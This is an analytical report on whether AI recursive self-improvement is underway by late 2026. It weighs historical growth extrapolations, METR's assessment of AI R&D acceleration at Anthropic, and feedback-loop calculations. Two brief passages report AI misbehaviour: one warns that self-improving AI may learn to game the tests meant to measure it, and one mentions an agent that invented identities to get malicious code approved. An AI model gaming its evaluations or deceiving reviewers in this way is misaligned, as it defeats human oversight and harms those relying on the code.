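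So the loop needs an independent check that can distinguish improvements from other changes. Zenil and colleagues themselves describe systems that have such a check and generate nearly all the material they learn from. A chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who won. A program that proves theorems can practise on its own attempts if a reliable proof checker rejects the bad ones, and a program that rewrites code can time how fast the new version runs. Zenil and colleagues see these examples as illustrations of their thesis, since the check comes from outside the model. They also concede that some leading models now combine language models with symbolic computation and are no longer purely statistical.

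Much of AI research resembles these examples. Researchers can test whether a new training method reaches the same accuracy with fewer chips, and Chan and colleagues expect AI agents to learn quickly from such tests. The argument is stronger for abilities without a cheap and trustworthy test. They give biology as an example, because feedback from the real world is slow, noisy and costly. Self-improvement might therefore run away in efficiency, mathematics and programming and leave other abilities far behind. Even in those areas, it could go wrong if the AI got better at passing the tests than at what they were meant to measure. That danger grows once the AI designs the tests as well.

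Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a different condition, based on von Neumann's work on self-copying machines. He thought that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. A machine that reproduces itself needs a description of itself and the machinery to follow it. Zhang and colleagues argue by analogy that, to improve itself without help, an AI may need to read, simulate and modify a complete enough description of its own workings. A theorem in the theory of computation guarantees that programs with this kind of access can exist, but Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that present language models have it. They note that models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and that more ambitious systems still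 depend on external tests.

This condition applies to a model working alone. An AI company already has the model's full description, the code that trained it and the means to change both, and can give an AI agent access to them. The relevant loop may well be the one Burtsev describes, which includes the researchers, the computers and the testing procedures as well as the AI. Such a loop could accelerate for years before any single model understood itself in the sense Zhang and colleagues require.

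## Does the record of past acceleration support the idea?

For most of history, technology could speed up its own progress only through people. Better crops and tools fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that if this process never stopped, world population would go to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has just passed, and world population is a little more than 8.2 billion.

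### The forecast for 13 November 2026

If births exceed deaths at a constant rate, a population grows exponentially. If crowding lowers that rate, growth levels off, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different, because they can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

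dN/dt = a · N^(1+1/k)

The solution goes to infinity at a finite date. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date. The typical error was about 7 percent. Some of the coverage this November, such as UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), called the model exponential, though it is hyperbolic.

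The table compares the formula with World Bank figures from the series *Population, Total for World* and *Population Growth for World* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 1.4% (1961) |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.03 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
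| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The 1960 population formula predicted well for three decades, and if anything its figures were too low. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on an October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula beat the usual demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the real population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993. By 2020 the formula's prediction was more than three times the real population.

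The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1 percent in 1963, and from 1975 it was always below the rate that the formula required. The total was still ahead of the formula in 1987, when Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, because the fast growth of the 1960s had built up a lead that took decades to disappear. Anyone who claims that a quantity is growing hyperbolically therefore has to show that its growth rate is still rising, not just that the total matches the curve.

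The forecast is still wrong after allowing for its margin of error. The margin was 5.5 years either way, so the latest date within it is in 2032. With that date and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025.

The fit failed because prosperity stopped producing more people. As countries grew richer and fewer children died, parents had smaller families. The global fertility rate has halved, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demography of his own time for a permanent pattern. He adds that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

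Von Foerster's forecast applies only if population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", as the paper's subtitle states. The paper ends by recommending that people cut the birth rate by about half, and they have since done roughly that. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population, and the date he chose is also his birthday.

### Two readings of economic growth

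Economic output could in principle keep accelerating after population growth slows. The post *Hyperbolic growth* uses the economist Brad DeLong's reconstructed figures to list how long world output took to double, starting from the year 1. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and the later ones up to 1975 took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer. So growth accelerated enormously over two thousand years but has not accelerated in the past fifty.

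One can read these numbers as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, or as a single process that keeps speeding up. The economist Robin Hanson takes the first view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), where he fits two million years of output with three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode followed the same pattern, a doubling time of fifteen years would shrink to about eight weeks. Growth within each mode is exponential, so output in his model never reaches infinity.

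Hanson says that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and he is right to be cautious. Three modes give only two transitions, which is too few to show how the next would go, or whether there will be one. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he also used his model to predict that the industrial economy, still speeding up, would approach a doubling time of about six years, or growth of 12 percent a year. Doubling times have instead lengthened since 1975.

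David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, models output since 10,000 BCE with a single equation in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Growth tends to rise with the level of output, while random shocks push it up or down. In the fitted model, output is almost certain to explode to infinity, with a median date of 2047, and Roodman (2026) gives the same date. He does not take the infinity literally. If the model also includes natural resources that growth can use up, an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable over the long run than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

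Roodman also reports that most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. This fit is too close, because only about a fifth of the observations should fall in that range if the model had the amount of chance right. The historical series is smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because scholars filled the gaps between a few ancient estimates with smooth curves.

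### How weak the early figures are

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so DeLong built his series, as Hanson explains, by joining modern output figures to population estimates for much earlier periods. Output figures for the distant past are therefore largely population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person. The economic studies are not independent of the population studies, so von Foerster, Hanson and Roodman are not three separate confirmations of the same pattern.

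The population estimates are uncertain too. In *Testing My Growth Model* Hanson calls the data on the foraging and early farming eras "pretty poor". Small errors in a total can become large errors in a growth rate. If the population was 300 million in the year 1000 and either 150 or 300 million in the year 1, average growth was either 0.07 percent a year or zero. Historians would need better figures to tell a smooth acceleration from a jump.

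A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, apparently Roodman himself, concedes that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may add little to verbal debate. He also explains that drawing a curve through the points proves nothing, because any shape, even the Manhattan skyline, will fit if every departure from it can be called an error. A real test needs a model that also specifies how large the departures should be.

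Nordhaus looked for an economic singularity in modern data rather than the ancient figures. As in the models of AI research, the outcome depends on how easily one input can replace another. If computing readily replaces other inputs, it makes up a growing share of the economy and raises overall growth. Signs of an approaching singularity would include faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. He concluded in 2015 that the singularity was not near. His tests predate today's AI, so they cannot rule out a later change, but economists can repeat them whenever new statistics come out.

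### Kurzweil's curves and Modis's

Kurzweil's best evidence is that the price of computing has fallen roughly exponentially for more than a century, while engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, grows fast and then levels off near a limit. But he argues that a new technology takes over each time, so the whole sequence keeps growing exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he extends it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life, brains and human technology, to the 2040s.

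The price of computing is measured, but the cosmic part of the argument depends on lists of milestones, and the choice of milestones can produce the apparent acceleration. Suppose someone picks events from 10 billion years ago, one billion, 100 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth as long as the last, so on logarithmic scales the events fall on a straight line leading to the present. A scholar in 1500 who chose events in the same way would have found the same line, leading to 1500. Lists of great events tend to follow this pattern because people remember recent history in finer detail than the remote past.

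Kurzweil answered the charge that he had hand-picked events by combining fifteen lists from different sources. That deals with personal bias, but all the compilers were looking back from about the same time, so they share the same hindsight.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's milestones but drew the opposite conclusion from them. He holds that anything that grows under competition eventually meets a limit, and that an S-curve looks exponential at first. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, reports examples from Modis including world population, American oil production and the progress of computer chips. Modis expects future milestones to come less and less often. He puts the ceiling for computers at about 10^25 operations a second, whereas Kurzweil expects them eventually to pass 10^50.

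The early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to its limit. Take a technology that doubles every two years and has reached 1 percent of its ceiling. Over the next seven years it grows to 10 percent, while its growth rate falls by only about a tenth, too little to notice in noisy data. Six or seven years later it is halfway to the ceiling, and its growth rate has nearly halved. An engineer who knew why the ceiling was there could have predicted this slowdown, but not from the early curve alone.

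This also counts against Modis. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of users to settle at about 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at 92 percent and still rising, though they note that Modis had offered his forecast as a rough illustration. Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about when the curves level off. If so, more curve-fitting will not settle their dispute, which depends on physical and economic limits that neither man can read off a graph.

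### How the dated predictions have done

People forecast dates for a technological break before computers existed. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams argued from the growth of coal output that the progress of thought would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The table lists his forecast with the better-known ones.

| Forecast | What it said | Standing in late 2026 |
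|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Infinitely fast progress by 2025 | Failed |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Infinite population on 13 November 2026, if past growth continued | Failed as a forecast, though the condition did not hold |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, in the twentieth century | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Cannot be scored as worded |
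| Vinge, 1993 | The singularity itself between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Hanson, 1998 | A much faster growth mode within about fifty years | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level machine intelligence by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open, and hard to score |

Good gave odds only a little better than even, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement, although no machine in 2000 came close to meeting his definition. Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, but he had predicted only that the "means" to create one would exist by then. If a laboratory builds one in 2029 with methods that already existed in 2023, his admirers could claim that he was right. His other forecast is much better because it dates the event itself. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that closes in four years.

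In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the economy may move to a doubling time of between one month and four years. This is the easiest claim to check, because even the slow end of that range means growth of about 19 percent a year, which national accounts would show. But he wrote only that this "may" happen, so he would not be wrong if it didn't.

Whether Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 comes true depends on what counts as human-level, which people still dispute. His bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor avoids this dispute by specifying a test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in long typed conversations with judges. There is no such test for his prediction that human life will be permanently transformed by 2045, and one could argue that antibiotics and the mobile phone have already done that.

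Kurzweil's date of 2045 and Roodman's of 2047 are for different events, so they don't confirm each other. Kurzweil extends the trend in computing to predict when machines and people will merge. Roodman estimates when a formula for world output will break down, given output in 2019, and 2047 is the middle of a wide range. Each further year of ordinary growth should push his date later.

### Whether history has a direction

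Fisher and Severini, who work in a university department of government, object to more than the choice of curve. In their view, people who expect AI to transform society make two assumptions that no engineering knowledge can support: that history follows one process over very long periods, and that this process leads somewhere. Kurzweil says so openly when he calls the singularity our "destiny". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, avoids such language, but in their reading he assumes the same thing by giving technology an inner drive. Their criticism also applies to Modis, because calling S-curves "natural" lumps together processes with very different causes.

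They add that believing powerful AI is inevitable can help bring it about. If enough governments and companies think it is coming whatever they do, each has a reason to race for it.

This criticism is strong against Kurzweil's cosmic story, and it fits von Foerster's mistake as Birchenall describes it. It is weaker against a growth model that includes the cause of the acceleration, because such a model predicts that growth will stop accelerating if the cause goes away. Fisher and Severini also go too far when they say that no scientific proof could settle whether technological growth will be exponential. Statisticians can check whether a growth rate is rising, as they did with world population, even though the future course of history may be beyond proof.

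Defenders of the singularity reply that a failed extrapolation does not refute the mechanism behind it. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *1960* (2019) that the singularity was on course until slowing population growth "cancelled" it. Technology had grown ever faster because each advance supported more people, some of whom made further advances. Industrial machinery replaced much human muscle but could not turn money into researchers, which AI might be able to do.

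Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, makes a similar point in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*. In the most plausible growth models, new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. Those models do not predict faster growth once extra output no longer brings extra people, so the steady growth since about 1880 does not count against them. They do predict that growth will accelerate again if extra output can again produce extra minds.

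The reply is logically sound, but it gives up most of what made the historical argument attractive. If the acceleration depended on a link between output and the number of people thinking, and that link broke in the twentieth century, nobody can get a date by extending the old curve. The years 2026 and 2047 both come from curves fitted to data from a world in which the thinkers were human and took about twenty years to raise. An AI feedback loop would have its own delays and its own returns to research, and it could run much faster than the old loop or fail to start. The historical record makes it more believable that growth can accelerate for a long time when its output feeds back into research, but finding out whether AI is restoring that feedback requires looking at AI itself.

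## What does the evidence from AI development show by late 2026?

People arguing about an intelligence explosion often mix up the claims that AI models are getting better quickly, that AI is speeding up the research behind them, and that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Each can be true without the next. A laboratory with ten times as many chips would build better models even if its researchers never used AI, and AI could double the pace of research once, as a good programming tool might, without any further acceleration. The evidence for fast improvement is public and very strong. The evidence that AI is speeding up research is fairly strong, though outsiders can't check most of it, and nobody has shown that the speed-up leads to further ones.

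### How fast the models are improving

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that never took the same test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 167, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) relates these scores to training compute, the computing power used to train a model. In past data, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a score about 15 points higher. By that conversion, the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra is equivalent to about a fourteenfold increase in training compute with unchanged methods.

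Seventeen points in thirteen months is about 16 points a year. Epoch measures about 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024, so the public figures show fast growth but little sign that it is getting faster. In September, the technologist and author Ramez Naam used this as one of his arguments that an explosion is not imminent, according to the blog Noahpinion.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time take those people. The tasks range from a few seconds of a developer's work to research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*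 reports that this "time horizon" was 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, but only 27 minutes if the model had to succeed 80 percent of the time. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

These estimates are unreliable because METR has too few long tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Once a model solves most of the longest ones, a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was already more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. Writing harder tasks is slow because paid experts have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long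 it takes.

Both measures also favour work with a clear right answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems. Debugging is a large part of AI research, so a high score on either measure doesn't show that a model could run a research project.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

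The case for a recent acceleration rests largely on models that the public cannot use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside examination of such models. METR carried out the work from 12 August to 29 October and published the assessment on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's list of the material it saw: test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees.

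METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

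The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR says its result might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

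METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is its most useful finding, because outsiders could not rule that explanation out. Earlier in the year, when the case for an acceleration rested mainly on Mythos, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's abilities might have come from an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

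METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic without AI would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80 percent is a judgement, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done in the same year without Claude.

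A doubling also implies a very large change in software. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. If both affect the index in the same way, as their model assumes, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency would have to grow about fortyfold a year to double the pace of progress, or six- to sevenfold to raise it by 30%. These estimates of past growth are industry averages, whereas METR saw Anthropic's own figures. Still, fortyfold growth is hard to believe, and Anthropic may instead have become better at training models for the kind of task the index covers.

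Readers cannot check which is right, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis by Anthropic in the coming weeks.

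In September Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration, which conflicts with METR's conclusion less than it seems to. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. All three estimates fall within METR's interval, which extends both below and above 2. Whether there is a sustained twofold acceleration therefore depends on a few recent models and on how long the acceleration has to last to count as sustained.

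METR and Anthropic disagree more about the summer. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

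### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also publishes an estimate of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the measure is not independent of the systems it assesses. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data are a weak basis for the second date, because the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest for AI.

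Anthropic's staff gave METR a more modest picture in interviews, saying that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and seldom contributes entirely on its own. METR saw signs that this would soon change. Some evidence suggests that Claude's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025.

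OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. The company reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But according to a September report by Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Naam concludes from OpenAI's data that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process.

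Researchers' own estimates are far higher. In October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's overall gain.

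METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers in the spring. The workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged AI's effect on their work before. An influential METR trial in 2025 had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

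Productivity gains can also be estimated roughly from the amount of code engineers merge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. If the new code were as good as the old, and coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, METR (2026) calculates with a standard economic formula that output would be multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

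If researchers get 2.8 times as much done, their laboratory speeds up by less than that, because research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has the same weight in research, 2.8 times as much labour would increase research effort by about 40 percent. Even the twelvefold gain that employees claim would multiply it by only about 2.3. So very large personal gains could be real even if the company's pace only doubled.

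A controlled trial would be better evidence than any of this, but METR has found it hard to run one. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The programmers AI helps most were probably among them, so the trial probably understates the benefit.

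### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, give the clearest published test of whether better AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = r × s × e

Here r is the growth model's returns to research, s is the number of index points gained from better algorithms, and e is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point. If their product is above 1, AI can speed up its own progress without more people or chips.

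They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. For s they use 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, so tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. To keep up the same pace, those 7 points must triple research effort, which takes an increase of about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research effort by more than 15 percent.

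The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey about Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, or a loop strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the loop appears to be getting stronger.

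The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The table changes one at a time and leaves the rest as published.

| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.56 |
| AI made engineers twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Labour makes up only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

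All of these alternatives are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and labour is only part of research. They also expect each new point to be worth more than the last, as in the fourth row, and they cite an estimate of tenfold growth in efficiency. That estimate would put r at about 2.1 if research inputs still tripled each year. But inputs may now be growing faster too, given how much more computing power OpenAI uses for coding agents, and that would lower r. The calculation suggests that the loop was below the threshold in early 2026, but it cannot rule out that it was above.

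Naam has estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to run away. The third row of the table is close to the lower end of that range. Much of his case is that AI research has diminishing returns, so further acceleration would take exponentially more money and computing power. His claim that progress had not accelerated is now less well supported, since he made it about two months before METR published its findings on Anthropic's unreleased models.

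The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion in a different way. According to Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The rising cost is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten times as much compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch index whatever the starting level. Each further point therefore takes more compute even if research is no harder than before. The second finding matters more, but a runaway can still happen if research effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

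The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues from AI's progress in mathematics that it will match the best human AI researchers. As Noahpinion quotes him, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar to mathematics because people can check the results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. Once AI matches the best researchers, he expects it to work ten times as fast and around the clock, so that each automated researcher does about fifty times as much work in a week as a person.

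Doing fifty times as much work does not necessarily produce fifty times as much progress. If computing power is as hard to replace as in the earlier example with σ = 0.5, fifty times the work slightly less than doubles research effort. If labour has a weight of one-third and replaces compute more easily, effort rises about 3.7 times. Patel's comparison also works better for parts of AI research with reliable tests that need few resources than for new designs for the largest models.

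AI could produce a large but temporary surge in progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, of which AI can improve only one. If both parts use the same amount of compute at first, even reducing one part's compute to zero only halves the total. Progress would be fast for a while and then depend on the other part. METR's findings fit such a surge about as well as they fit the start of a runaway. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it has little confidence in its current view.

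Money could keep the acceleration going where software alone would not. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop in a fuller version of their model, in which the software loop can be below 1 while the total is above 1. They expect the revenue loop to work more slowly than the software loop. Laboratories still fund much of their spending with investors' money, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as the quality of the models.

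The year's security incidents are not evidence of runaway improvement, because none of the agents involved built a better successor. In one incident, a test that Axios describes, an Anthropic agent invented identities to get malicious code approved.

### What outsiders cannot see

Fast progress alone is poor evidence of a runaway, so Burtsev wants estimates, over several generations of models, of how much each gain helps later research and how quickly that research gets harder. AI companies have most of the data needed. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research spending goes to running AI, though it is one of the most important numbers in their model. They also want to know how much training compute new models use and what share of technical advances AI produces.

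Some of this evidence would be easy to collect. One suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. Their answers would give a rough idea of how far clever AI could make up for a shortage of chips.

Until then, most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey in it provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, which gave it reasons to look both fast and safe. METR takes no payment for its work, but it relies on the companies for access to their models and data. Its finding of a doubling covers only one company, and OpenAI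 and Google may have sped up more, less or not at all.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Odds or date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast as before | 20% by 2029 |
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | The same | 8% by 2029 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI exists that could build its own successor without help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
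| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, on a demanding definition | Median of 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2047 |

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts are for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its medians are conditional on this happening before 2100, which the typical expert on its panel considers 80 percent likely. Clark's forecast requires much less, because an AI that is excellent at programming and training models could build its successor long before it was a better judge or nurse manager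 than most people in those jobs. He and the institute's panel could therefore both be right. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast.

The 2025 forecasts of faster growth in effective compute already look cautious. If Anthropic's internal index tracks effective compute as Cunningham and colleagues assume, METR's estimate puts the company about halfway from its old pace to the tripling, with more than two years to go. But the index covers only one company, and METR's interval is wide.

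Forecasts for 2026 were often too low as well. Thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Thezvi puts METR's result several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 and that many readers thought too fast. Thezvi adds that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can improve itself without people. That extrapolation goes well beyond what the forecasting errors show. Forecasters underestimated how much AI would help researchers, and that help alone could explain METR's doubling.

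## What is an institutional transition in decision-making?

A government office can hand its decisions to software that never improves itself. Computers were deciding routine student grant applications in the Netherlands by the late 1980s, long before technology executives announced a singularity.

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that determines who may decide what, such as a court, an agency or a firm. Mahoney and Thelen point out in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that nearly every definition includes some persistence, since people cannot easily change an institution overnight. Decision authority is the power to settle a question on the institution's behalf, such as whether an applicant gets a benefit. An institutional transition is a lasting shift in who or what settles those questions, whether or not the formal rules change.

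The definition works best when applied to one class of decisions at a time. A tax office might let software settle ordinary returns while its staff still decide every case of suspected fraud, so asking whether the whole office had gone through a transition would make little sense.

Much of what people call "adopting AI" falls outside the definition. A judge who searches past cases with an AI program and then decides the case herself is using a tool. An agency whose computer prints and posts decisions made by officials has automated a clerical step. If a bank lets a model approve loans in March and gives the job back to its loan officers in April, decision-making did shift, but too briefly to count. No set number of months makes a change lasting, though a change is harder to undo once the institution has dismissed or retrained the people who used to decide.

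An institutional transition can be good or bad. It can involve a machine that isn't intelligent, or no machine at all. For example, a parliament brings one about when it takes a power away from a king.

### Formal and real authority

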